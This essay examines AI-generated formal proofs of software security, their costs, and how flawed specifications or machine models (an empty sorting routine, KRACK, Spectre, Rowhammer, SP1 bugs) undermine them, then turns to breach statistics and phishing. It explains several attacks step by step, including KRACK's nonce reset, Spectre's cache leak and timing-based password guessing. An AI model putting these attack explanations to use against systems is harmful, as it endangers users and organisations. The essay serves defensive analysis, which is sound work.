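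An attempted proof can reveal bugs even if it is never finished. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team got 16 sets of fixes for a software kit from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who both work at Runtime Verification, a company that does this kind of work for clients, call the result good news but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. A defender who only fixes the bugs a proof attempt turns up has a better way to search, but is still racing attackers to find and patch the rest.

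### Signal's code on a phone processor

On November 10, Google DeepMind published a result with a more ambitious specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the standard implementation of the Signal protocol, in the machine code for the 64-bit Arm processors used in nearly all phones.

In their system, one agent writes the specification in Lean with guidance from people. A team of other agents then searches for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification. This check guards against a prover weakening the theorem to make it easier to prove.

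The specification covers the handshake, in which two phones agree on a first secret key, and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys as a conversation goes on. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper can't learn the first key.
- **Authentication:** each side is really talking to the holder of the other's key.
- **Forward secrecy:** a thief who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
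- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the phones have exchanged new secrets that the thief doesn't have.

Some of the proofs are symbolic, treating encryption as perfect, so that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. Others are computational, treating encryption as an algorithm and the attacker as having limited computing power. These depend on hardness assumptions like those behind other public-key schemes.

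The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. If those 26,000 lines are right and Lean's kernel is sound, nobody needs to read the other 99.6%. But 26,000 lines is still a lot to get right, and critics of Necula's later checker for Java thought about the same number of trusted lines was too many.

Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the process took four weeks and that DeepMind tested it on two bugs Signal had already fixed. The team put each bug back into a separate copy of the code, and both times the system produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is a useful test of the specification, because one too weak to rule out a serious bug would have let the faulty copy through. But two bugs are a small sample, and the team already knew both bugs when it chose them.

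The program was also much smaller than the Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes it as a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages that uses part of libsignal. It doesn't include group chats or the app around the library, which shows messages on the screen and stores them on the phone, so an attacker who can read the screen can still get messages without breaking the protocol.

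### Machine code or source code?

Both projects chose machine code, although it is much harder for people to read than C. A proof about C code needs an exact description of what C programs mean, and the language's standard leaves some cases undefined. Such a proof also protects users only if the compiler works correctly. Processor instructions have simpler definitions, and a proof about them covers compiler mistakes, handwritten machine code and programs in any language.

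Anthropic and Theorem picked RISC-V, a processor design with a small, regular set of instructions. However, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes their acknowledgement that most users have x86 or Arm processors and link the libraries to glibc, a larger C library that programs load when they start.

Leip's team at the security firm Zellic is working with another company, V12, on that harder case. On x86, a simple program with glibc runs about ten times as many different instructions before its own code begins. For example, the RISC-V version of the routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and four jumps, while the version glibc chose for the team's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

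The project began in mid-September, and by October 30 it had a Lean proof covering complete runs of one x86 program with glibc. The proof assumes a specific processor, no outside interference, and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. It also doesn't rule out a crash during start-up. Before an AI that can prove things about RISC-V can repeat the work on a laptop's processor, somebody has to build and check a much bigger machine model.

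Other teams work from source code. Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, in Rust, and uses a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust into Lean for proof. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a similar pipeline, built with the Ethereum Foundation, for proving that cryptographic code in Rust matches its mathematical definition. The pipeline uses both Aeneas and hax. Proofs about source code can be shorter and can survive a change of compiler. But users have to trust the compiler and the translator, and Kobeissi used five small programs to show how hax's translation can differ from what the compiled program does.

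### What a proof costs now

The 6.5 million lines for Signal average about 230,000 a day, more than the whole seL4 proof. Line counts exaggerate the difference because a proof about machine code has to account for every instruction, so time is a better measure. According to Schock, DeepMind says such tasks used to take expert teams years. If this one would have taken three years, the agents were about 40 times faster, compared with the three to ten times expected in the essay.

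The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released allows a rough estimate of what AI-written proofs cost. An internal Claude model, about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, wrote the proof's 13 million lines using about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as about as capable as Fable 5.1 for most work, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists its price as $20 per million output tokens. At that price, the proof would cost about $120,000, or a little under one cent per line.

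If proofs about programs used tokens at the same rate, the bill would be:

| Proof | Lines | Estimated cost of output |
|---|---|---|
| One OSS-Fuzz harness | 600,000 | $5,500 |
| Signal's protocol code | 6.5 million | $60,000 |
| All 239 harnesses | 180 million | $1.7 million |

These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. Proofs about machine code may cost less per line than proofs in mathematics because they may be more repetitive. The tokens agents read also cost money. If agents read ten tokens for every one they write, reading would triple the bill at the full input price of $4 per million tokens, but would add only 10% if all of it qualified for the 95% discount on repeated text.

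Prices are also falling. Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run on typical work than Opus 5, so a proof that costs $5,500 would have cost about $9,200 on the older model, if that model could have found it at all. For comparison, seL4's 20 person-years of work would cost $4 million at $200,000 per person-year. seL4's guarantee is much stronger, though, because its developers proved functional correctness, while the harness proofs mostly rule out crashes.

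None of this refutes the rule that proof effort grows with the square of a program's size. A typical program in the Anthropic study had 18,000 instructions, which probably makes it smaller than seL4. Claude proved many small programs, and the rule already predicts that small programs take little effort. The formula gives 200,000 person-years for one program of a million lines, but only 2,000 in total for a hundred separate programs of 10,000 lines.

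Engineers can get some of that saving in a large program by dividing it into parts, each with a contract that states what it requires and guarantees. A proof about one part then relies on the other parts' contracts, not on their code. Engineers can divide new software this way from the start, but old software often lacks clear boundaries because any function may be able to change data that belongs to another. No AI system has yet proved a program the size of a web browser, so it is unclear how large a program this method can handle.

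### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof about machine code covers one exact sequence of bytes. When developers add a feature, they need a new proof and sometimes a new specification. Even if the source code stays the same, a newer compiler may produce different instructions. In either case, the old proof remains valid only for the old machine code.

If a library releases a new version every month, writing a new proof for each version would cost $66,000 a year for one harness, at $5,500 a proof. If agents could reuse 90% of the earlier proof, that would fall to about $6,600. *Pre-QED* says the method still needs a way to reuse proofs for code that programs share. Each of the 239 programs has its own copy of the C library, so ideally one proof about a common routine would work for all of them.

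Urgent repairs are a harder case. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in unproved code, developers will want to release the fix in hours, while a proof may take days. They can release the fix first and prove it afterwards, but users then go without the guarantee while attackers are focused on the code.

Someone also has to pay for the proofs. A Strange Attractor's essay points out that everyone benefits from a proof of a widely used library, but its maintainers bear most of the cost. A company or government could solve this by paying for one proof and publishing it.

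Earlier verified software often had few users. The essay's example is miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic. It took ten years to develop, and few people adopted it. Applications written for the popular library OpenSSL would have needed rewriting to use it. Verifying the machine code of software people already run avoids this obstacle, if the proof covers the version they have installed.

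### The proof sets the standard

A company that relies on patching has to search its software for vulnerabilities again whenever attackers get a stronger model. It wouldn't have to redo a proof for that reason, so the prover only has to be capable enough to complete the proof, however strong the attacker is.

How capable the prover must be depends partly on how well someone has divided up the work. Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which. An agent could pick one unproved statement from the map and work on it without keeping track of the whole proof.

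The proof checker makes it safe for the model to be wrong most of the time. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right nine times in ten. Without a checker, the chance that every step is right is about 1 in 10^46. With a checker that rejects every bad step, the model can retry until each step is right, which takes about 1,111 attempts on average for the whole proof. This is why Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up while writing proofs.

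Retrying works only if the model can eventually find each step. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand times as much computation as one that always succeeds, which might be practical for a few hard steps. If the model can't find even one step, the proof stays unfinished, and the vulnerability may be in the unproven part. Unlike patching, which gives some benefit for every flaw found, a proof gives its guarantee only when it is complete.

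Many users can share one strong prover, though, because an AI company can find a proof once and publish it for anyone to check.

### Weaker and open models

Models recently became capable enough to prove real software secure at scale. In 2025, even the best model on VERINA rarely found a valid proof on its first attempt. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that an early version of Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but needed a person to manage the project. By the autumn of 2026, teams of agents were writing millions of lines.

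These large proofs came from Claude and Gemini, closed models that only their makers can run or modify. The makers were partly demonstrating their own products, so their choice of models doesn't prove that open models would have failed. But there is little evidence for open models. On a rerun of part of the vericoding benchmark in Lean, models with openly available weights did slightly better than in the original test, while American closed models that answered without extended reasoning scored about the same. OpenNET reports that the French company Mistral has published Leanstral, a model meant for writing verified code. None of this comes close to a proof of a whole compiled library.

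Benchmarks that allow one attempt per task are also a poor guide to what a model can do with a good map of the problem, a checker and weeks of retries. Better organisation, as well as better models, probably contributed a lot to the jump from the 2025 scores to the proofs of late 2026. An open model with the same support might do much better than its scores suggest, and somebody could find out cheaply by testing one on the harness proofs that Claude has already completed.

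The price of access is less of a barrier than it was. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Andrews and Zhang used a model that anyone can pay to use. A small team with a few subscriptions can therefore prove something substantial, but the team depends on a company that could raise the price or withdraw the model.

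A defender can also mix models. If a proof has 30,000 intermediate theorems and a cheap model can prove 99% of them, the defender needs a stronger, more expensive model only for the remaining 300. The defender doesn't have to trust either model, because the checker checks every proof the same way.

### When attackers use the same models

Attackers can use a good prover too. If Claude's attempts to prove 123 libraries safe exposed hundreds of bugs, an attacker who runs the same attempts on the same public code will find many of them. DeepMind's test on Signal illustrates the danger, since a proof that a program is insecure gives an attacker a good idea of where to strike. A defender who finds a flaw this way is therefore in a race with attackers until users have installed the fix, and the side with the stronger model still has the advantage.

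However, the race ends once the defender has dealt with every failed proof step, whether the cause was a bug, a missing fact or a weakness in the prover, and the checker accepts the proof. An attacker who then attempts the same proof on the repaired program learns only that the theorem is true.

How long attackers can search unproved software for vulnerabilities depends on whether it has already been released. Developers can finish proving new software before they release it, so outsiders get no chance to search an unproved version. But companies have already shipped millions of lines of code that both attackers and defenders can search, so defenders of old software benefit from getting the strongest models first, even when they plan to rely on proofs.

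## What if the specification or the machine model is wrong?

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving. No program can reliably detect a specification that permits an attack or a machine model that omits some behavior of real hardware, so defenders have to notice these mistakes before attackers do.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a bank wants a routine that sorts a list of payments from smallest to largest. A programmer writes this specification: in the output, no number is smaller than the one before it. The following Lean program comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification:

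```lean
def mySort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (l : List Nat) :
    (mySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The routine throws the payments away and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the kernel accepts the proof.

The specification must also require each value to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the output be as long as the input would let the routine turn [30, 10, 20] into [0, 0, 0]. Requiring only that the same values appear in both lists would let it turn [20, 10, 20] into [10, 10, 20], which changes a payment of 20 into a payment of 10. Together, the exact-count rule and the ordering rule allow only one output for each input, and a programmer can prove that too.

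An impossible assumption can make a theorem just as useless. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. Testers asked an AI tool to translate a false statement into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The tool declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number x satisfies 3^x = 5. The theorem therefore applies to no case, and Lean will accept a proof that the answer is 51, or any other number.

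### What the Wi-Fi proofs left out

A specification can also be right about everything it mentions but omit something that matters. This happened with WPA2, which was the standard protection for Wi-Fi for many years. When a phone joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, called the handshake, to agree on a fresh key. The phone then encrypts each packet with the key and a counter that goes up by one each time. It must never use the same counter value twice with the same key.

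A 2005 paper by He, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other researchers proved the encryption secure as long as no counter value repeats. Matthew Green writes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017) that apparently nobody had looked closely at how the handshake and the encryption worked together.

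In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens did, and published an attack called KRACK:

1. The phone receives the third handshake message, installs the key and sets its counter to 0. It sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks the confirmation. Meanwhile, the phone starts sending encrypted data.
3. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter to 0.
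5. The phone's next packets reuse counter values that it has already used with this key.

The encryption works much like the one-time pad. The key and counter generate the digits the phone adds to its message. Much internet traffic is predictable, so suppose the attacker can guess that the first digit of the phone's message was 3. The encrypted digit was 7, so the phone added 4. After the reset, the phone adds the same 4 to a secret digit and sends 9, so the secret digit is 5. The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 result remains true. The consequences were worse on Android 6, because the repeated message made the phone replace its key with zeros.

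Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* defends the earlier proofs, arguing that this behaviour was intentionally outside their scope and that a proof helps auditors by showing which areas are clear and which still need searching. That is a good way to use a proof, but twelve years passed before anyone published the attack.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 work, each of which was enough to hide KRACK. The 2005 model left out encryption, left out the repeated messages that reset counters, and tracked only one counter, which could only go up. Devices that follow the Wi-Fi standard can break that last rule, so this part of the model was wrong as well as incomplete.

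Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix for WPA2 with an informal argument for it, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. Neither had been proven secure, and a year later the same two researchers bypassed both. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included the encryption, the repeated messages and a sleep mode that the newer attacks had used. In it, the attacker gets the key as soon as any counter value repeats. Without the fixes, the model reproduced the KRACK attacks. With two of the proposed fixes added, an automatic prover confirmed that the keys stay secret, after about two hours of computing and some human guidance.

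Even this model left things out, including side channels and mistakes in particular devices. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) adapted a WPA2 model that had focused on repeated counters so that the attacker could guess common passwords, and this exposed another attack. Experts already knew that WPA2 was open to password guessing, but a prover can't find an attack that its model doesn't allow.

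Formal analysis can still find errors in a standard that careful programming would not fix. *What a Mesh* (2026) reports the first formal verification of the handshake in WPA3, the successor to WPA2. The analysis found several previously undocumented flaws in the specification, though not all of them lead to practical attacks.

### Spectre and Rowhammer

The machine model can be wrong even when the specification is complete. Consider a routine with a correct bounds check, where an outsider chooses i:

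```c
if (i < size)
    y = table[64 * buf[i]];
```

Fetching `size` from memory takes time, so a modern processor guesses whether the check will pass and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. The Spectre attack, which became public in 2018, exploits these guesses.

The attacker first sends many valid values of i, so that the processor starts to predict that the check will pass. They then send a value for which `buf[i]` lies outside the buffer, at a secret byte, say 72. The processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass, reads the 72 and fetches position 64 × 72 = 4,608 of the table. When the check fails, the processor discards y, but that part of the table stays in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker who can time accesses to the table finds that position 4,608 loads faster than the rest, and divides by 64 to recover the secret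 byte, 72.

A proof that this routine never reads outside its buffer would still be valid, because in an ordinary machine model the code guarded by a check does not run if the check fails, and reading memory leaves no trace. The processor also conforms to its manual, which specifies the results of instructions but not how long they take.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) notes that seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing. Böhme (2024) nevertheless says in *Guarantees in Security* that Spectre violated seL4's guarantee of confidentiality. The seL4 Foundation says the proof assumes that the hardware model captures every way information can leak, and adds, "We know this not to be the case." Trustworthy Systems, a research group at UNSW Sydney, lists a 2014 study of timing leaks on seL4 on its *Time Protection* page. The developers therefore knew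 about this kind of leak before Spectre, but a user who heard only that seL4 "provably" protects secrets probably did not.

Rowhammer breaks a more basic assumption, that reading memory doesn't change it. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge, and reading one row of bits over and over can disturb the charges in the rows next to it. Suppose a kernel stores a program's permission to change a file as a single bit, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". An attacker whose own data lies in the next row can flip the 0 to a 1 by reading that row hundreds of thousands of times in a fraction of a second, using only memory they are allowed to read.

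The usual machine model assumes that reading one memory address never changes another, so the proof doesn't cover this case. Trustworthy Systems lists correct hardware among the assumptions of the seL4 proof. A better model can include such faults, and researchers have proved in Lean that physically separating programs' memory keeps their secrets apart under every fault their model allows. That protection still depends on real chips not failing in ways the model leaves out.

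### Proofs about timing

A program can be functionally correct and still leak secrets through its running time. Suppose a program compares a guess with an eight-letter password and stops at the first wrong letter. It accepts the right password and rejects all others, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker with precise measurements can therefore find the letters one at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, instead of searching all 26^8 (about 209 billion) possible passwords. One response is to write code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets.

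A constant-time version compares all eight letters every time. Proving that code is constant-time typically means showing that any two runs that differ only in the secret take the same branches and access the same memory addresses.

Such a proof can fail to protect the program that runs. Böhme cites research showing that a compiler can preserve everything a program computes and still introduce leaks. For example, a programmer may overwrite a key with zeros after using it. A compiler can delete that step because the program never reads the zeros, and the key then stays in memory. A processor that guesses ahead may follow a branch that the program would never take. Researchers have therefore proposed contracts that specify exactly what a processor may leak. A proof about code can rely on such a contract, but someone still has to show that the processor meets it.

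The seL4 researchers want the kernel to stop timing leaks between programs, even careless or hostile ones. They call this time protection. The kernel must either divide each piece of shared hardware between the programs or reset it before the next program runs. A reset can take longer when there is more to clear, so the kernel also waits until every switch has taken the same amount of time. If switches would otherwise take 20 to 50 microseconds, the kernel makes them all take 50.

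Current processors don't allow all of this. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors the group tested had no way to reset many of the small memories inside each core, and some of these could not be switched off either. The group's partners at ETH Zurich have built a RISC-V processor with an instruction called `fence.t`, which resets all of them and then waits until a set time. Few people own such a processor, so this vulnerability remains for most users.

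The proof is also unfinished. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof would be possible on hardware with the right features. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) reported that the proof for an abstract model of the kernel was still in progress, with the C code to follow. The team first tried to record every address the kernel touches. Many existing proofs assume that reading memory changes nothing, and recording each read broke that assumption, leaving more than 685 places to repair. The team then switched to a different method. Work also stopped for a time when funding ran out.

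AI provers might speed up such repairs, but they can't add a missing instruction to processors that people already own. Time protection can also slow programs down. On one test system, programs that copied data to each other instead of sharing memory spent an extra 19 to 34% of their time per page of memory.

### How common are these errors?

The best-documented recent case concerns SP1 Hypercube, a system from Succinct Labs. It imitates a RISC-V processor to run a program and produce short cryptographic evidence that the result is correct, so others don't have to rerun it. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 of its RISC-V instructions in Lean.

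Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, compared the announcement with the actual theorems for the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM team, which works on systems of this kind. Only 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. The other 11 had these problems:

| Problem | Instructions |
|---|---|
| No theorem | 3 |
| Unfinished proof | 2 |
| Unfinished proof of the wrong specification | 4 |
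| Contradictory assumptions | 1 |
| An assumption that excludes valid inputs | 1 |

The four wrong specifications described instructions that load two or four bytes from memory as loading only one. The contradictory assumptions came from a copying mistake, which made a theorem apply only when the same number was both 0 and 1. SP1's implementation of the instruction covered by that theorem was correct all along, and Gunton says the intended theorem was easy to prove once the mistake was fixed.

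The assumption in the last row of the table hid a bug. A RISC-V jump instruction called JALR adds two numbers and rounds an odd result down to an even one. If the sum is 1,001, the program should continue at address 1,000. SP1 left out the rounding, so it rejected 1,001, which isn't a multiple of 4. The theorem assumed that the sum was always a multiple of 4, so it didn't cover this case. The bug could crash the system but not make it accept a false result, and compilers rarely produce such jumps. A standard RISC-V test suite exposed the bug, and Succinct fixed it.

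Mistakes are also common in the problems researchers use to test AI provers. A 2026 audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically certified. The rest depend more on judging what a statement should have meant, which is usually the hard part of checking a specification.

These figures show that experts can publish machine-checked theorems without noticing that some are empty or wrong. The figures aren't an error rate for verified software in general, because the SP1 announcement was particularly ambitious and concerned new work, and benchmark problems aren't used to protect computers.

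### Can a claim about security be final?

Böhme argues that verified software can't close the gap, because attackers face the real system, not a model of it. The defender may not know which properties matter, may define them badly, or may rely on an assumption that the attacker can break.

One of Böhme's examples is a tool for cropping pictures that Google released with Android 9 in 2018. In 2023, researchers found that it only marked part of the picture as cropped and left the data in the file. Someone who cropped a card number out of a photo could still have sent the number with it. Few people would have thought to specify that cropping must delete data. Böhme also describes a study of two small security architectures that came with proofs, in which researchers found nine assumptions behind the proofs and showed how to exploit each one.

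He recommends a loop in which defenders prove the system secure, try to attack the deployed system, add whatever they learn to the model or the specification, and repeat the proof. WPA2 went through something like this between 2005 and 2020.

Böhme goes too far when he says that we must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system. A system may have no such flaws even if nobody can be certain of that. A claim can be open to revision and still deserve a lot of confidence, as most scientific claims do. He himself counts seL4 and CompCert among the most secure systems ever built. But his loop stops only when the defender's attacks stop working, so its value depends on how good those attacks are, and a defender with a weak AI model may stop too early.

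In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have verified. When verification took years, other experts reviewed the work and researchers had reputations to protect, so an empty theorem was unlikely to survive. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can handle.

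This would help buyers, because "the kernel keeps secrets, except through timing" is much more useful than "the kernel is verified". But the SP1 announcement already named 62 instructions and listed several assumptions, and it was still wrong about 11 of the instructions. The list has to match the theorems, and someone other than the seller should check that it does.

A common reply to these worries is that a specification is much shorter than the code, so it is easier to review. This holds for sorting, where the same two rules cover every program, even one with thousands of lines of optimised code, and a careful reader can check the rules in minutes.

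For larger systems, the reply is only partly right. AlphaProof Code's proofs about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Böhme mentions that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to give two lectures on it. Sison adds that no one has yet proved quite what a developer would expect from reading seL4's manual. For example, researchers who verified software running on seL4 had to assume that calls that make a program wait for another program's signal behave as the manual describes.

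Reviewing a specification is more worthwhile when many projects share it. The official RISC-V description serves every project that proves something about RISC-V code, so many people have a reason to look for mistakes in it, and each correction helps them all. A specification written for one company's product may have only one careful reader.

### Can AI write specifications, and attack them?

AI is much better at writing specifications that look right than ones that match the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to specify how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps several computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known research paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, nearly all of the leading models' specifications were free of syntax errors, but they scored only about 46%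 for agreement with the real program.

In another study they cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. About 90 of every 100 statements compiled, but only about 60 had the intended meaning, so roughly 29 compiled but were wrong. In a third study, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in specifications for Rust programs. If they did equally well on the mathematics, they would miss about 7 of those 29. Using several judges would reduce that number only if they didn't all miss the same errors.

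AI seems more useful for finding flaws in specifications. After the JALR bug became known, Alex Hicks gave it to an AI agent as an example and asked the agent to list every theorem about SP1 with its assumptions, and to judge whether those assumptions made sense. The agent found the contradictory assumptions and the wrong load sizes, which Gunton says a manual review of the assumptions alone would not have caught.

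Several other attacks are simple enough to run automatically on every specification:

- **Look for an example.** Find one input that satisfies all the assumptions. This fails at once for the whole number x with 3^x = 5, and for SP1's contradictory theorem.
- **Try a useless program.** If a routine that returns an empty list meets the specification, the specification is too weak.
- **Put a bug back.** A good specification should reject a version of the program with a known flaw, as DeepMind's did with two old bugs in Signal's code.
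- **Compare with the real system.** Run the model and the actual program or processor on the same inputs. Tests like this found the JALR bug.

None of these would necessarily have found KRACK, because the proofs about the handshake and the encryption were each reasonable. Vanhoef found it when he reread a line of code that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. Defenders could use AI to check the same thing for every line of every protocol, and so could attackers. For this kind of flaw, the defender does need a model about as good as the attacker's, or a head start.

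The official description of a processor doesn't mention the guesses that Spectre exploits, so an AI that studied only that description would be unlikely to find the attack. Finding it requires running programs on real chips and measuring what happens. Böhme cites Domas, a researcher who built a tool to search through the instructions that x86 processors accept. The tool found previously unknown instructions and serious hardware faults. Anyone can buy the same chips and run the same search, but chip makers can do so first, before the chips go on sale.

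## Which attacks and which software do these methods not reach?

Even if every program were flawless, attackers could still log in with a stolen password, talk an employee into helping them, or find a database that someone left open to the internet. In each case the software can be working exactly as specified. Records from 2025 suggest that flawless code would have stopped about three in ten data breaches, perhaps up to half if hidden flaws contributed to many of the others.

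### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, collects cases from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and firms that respond to attacks. It counts an incident as a breach only if data definitely reached someone who had no right to it.

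*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, covers a narrower set of cases, the firm's own investigations during 2025 in which it could tell how the attacker first got in. It records an exploit only if the flaw has an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| How the attack began | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 27% | 32% |
| Deception by email, phone or message | 19% | 17% |
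| Stolen or guessed login | 12% | 9% |
| Insiders (and, for Verizon, employees' mistakes) | 12% | 6% |
| Other or unknown | 30% | 36% |

Verizon's published figure for exploits is 31%, but it leaves out breaches caused by mistakes and insider misuse. The table puts them back in.

Flawless code would have stopped the attacks in the first row and some of those in the last. Mandiant's last row includes attacks that used access another group had already gained (10%), malicious or hacked websites (8%) and compromised suppliers (5%). Some of these must have started with a software flaw. If half of the attacks in the last row did, the share that flawless code would have stopped rises to 42% in Verizon's data and 50% in Mandiant's.

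Breaches would fall by less than that, because attackers can switch methods. Verizon found that criminals typically charge about $700 for an ordinary account at a company they have already broken into, and about $1,300 for an administrator's. If half of the attackers who relied on a flaw had instead bought a login or found some other way in, flawless code would have reduced breaches by only about 15%.

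Exploits' share of break-ins also depends on where an organisation keeps its data. SecurityWeek reports that exploits accounted for only 6% of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated, compared with 23% for phone calls that tricked employees. A company that rents its software from a cloud provider runs little code of its own to exploit, so attackers go after its logins.

All these figures are old by AI standards. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities. Kutscher (2026), writing for Mandiant in *M-Trends 2026*, does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. If AI has since doubled the number of breaches that start with an exploit and changed nothing else, their share in Verizon's data would now be about 43%.

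### When the software works as intended

In the first half of 2025, a group that Mandiant calls UNC6040 phoned employees and persuaded them to approve a business application that the group secretly controlled. The companies' cloud service then gave the application their data, because an authorised user had approved it. A proof that the service shares data only with approved applications would not have prevented the theft.

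Misconfiguration is a similar problem. In one of Verizon's datasets, 37% of organisations had a cloud administrator account that needed only a password. Formal methods can help because access rules are precise enough for a computer to analyse. For example, a tool can prove that no stranger can read a certain database, and Amazon offers its cloud customers checks of this kind. But someone still has to decide who should have access, and Verizon asks what counts as an "excessive permission" when a cloud service has so many detailed settings.

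Malicious dependencies are harder to count. Most programs include packages written by strangers, and an attacker who takes over a popular package can add code that steals passwords. That code may be memory-safe and free of bugs. Verizon found that suppliers or other outside companies were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, but that figure includes ordinary flaws in suppliers' products and break-ins at companies that store other people's data. Mandiant puts tampered software in its "other" category, which makes up 13% of cases.

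Proof-carrying code could stop some of these attacks. A package that formats dates doesn't need to use the network, so the receiver could demand a proof that it never does. This doesn't work as well for a package meant to send data, because the receiver would have to specify which data may go where.

These methods don't stop insiders, who already have permission to use the systems. Most of the insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Korean IT workers who had got remote jobs under false identities. Verizon estimates that such workers used about 15,000 stolen identities, typically three to five each, which suggests a few thousand people. Accomplices kept the company laptops running in the country where the workers claimed to be, and some employers considered the impostors among their best new recruits.

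### Does defence against deception need a stronger AI?

AI makes deception easier. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups it had caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Among the break-in techniques they used AI for, 44% involved phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Cisco Talos (2026) describes an attack in early 2026 that used a fake login page anyone could make with a few AI prompts and no code.

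AI's help with writing phishing messages has so far had little visible effect on break-ins at organisations. Phishing started 16% of the outside attacks in Verizon's data, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI helps inexperienced criminals write fluent messages, but that fluency alone may not fool more employees.

Cheaper messages could still matter, because one mistake may be enough. In companies' own phishing tests, a typical email got 1.4% of recipients to click. If employees decide independently, emailing 50 of them gives an attacker a 51% chance of at least one click, and emailing 300 gives a 98% chance. Calls and text messages did better, at about 2%, but that figure comes from only 35 test campaigns. An AI that can hold convincing phone conversations with hundreds of people at once would remove the main limit on such calls, which is the caller's time.

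Spotting deception depends on how capable the defender is relative to the attacker. A filter has to recognise fraudulent messages, and a better writer can make them look more like real ones. Employees face the same problem, and training them may not keep up with improvements in the models.

Other defences don't require anyone to spot the fraud. A passkey is a secret key that stays on the user's phone or computer and works only with the website that registered it. Even if a persuasive message leads an employee to a perfect copy of the company's login page, the device won't sign in there, because the address is different.

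Attackers look for ways around such protections. UNC3944, another group in Mandiant's cases, phoned help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for new passwords and changes to their login protection. Kutscher adds that attackers also steal the tokens that keep people logged in, which lets them skip the login. A company can respond with more rules that leave no room for persuasion, such as requiring resets in person, making tokens expire quickly and having two people approve any large payment. The last rule also helps against insiders, unless both approvers take part in the fraud.

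Such limits matter more as attacks speed up. Criminals who break in often pass their access to another group, which then does the more serious damage. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No human can investigate an alert in 22 seconds, so a defender needs either an automatic response or limits set before the attack. An automatic response has to tell an attack from normal work, which again pits the defender's capability against the attacker's.

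### AI agents that read untrusted text

Proofs need a specification, and for some software nobody knows how to write one. For example, nobody can state mathematically which emails are spam or which pictures show a cat. The same problem applies to AI agents, which can also take actions.

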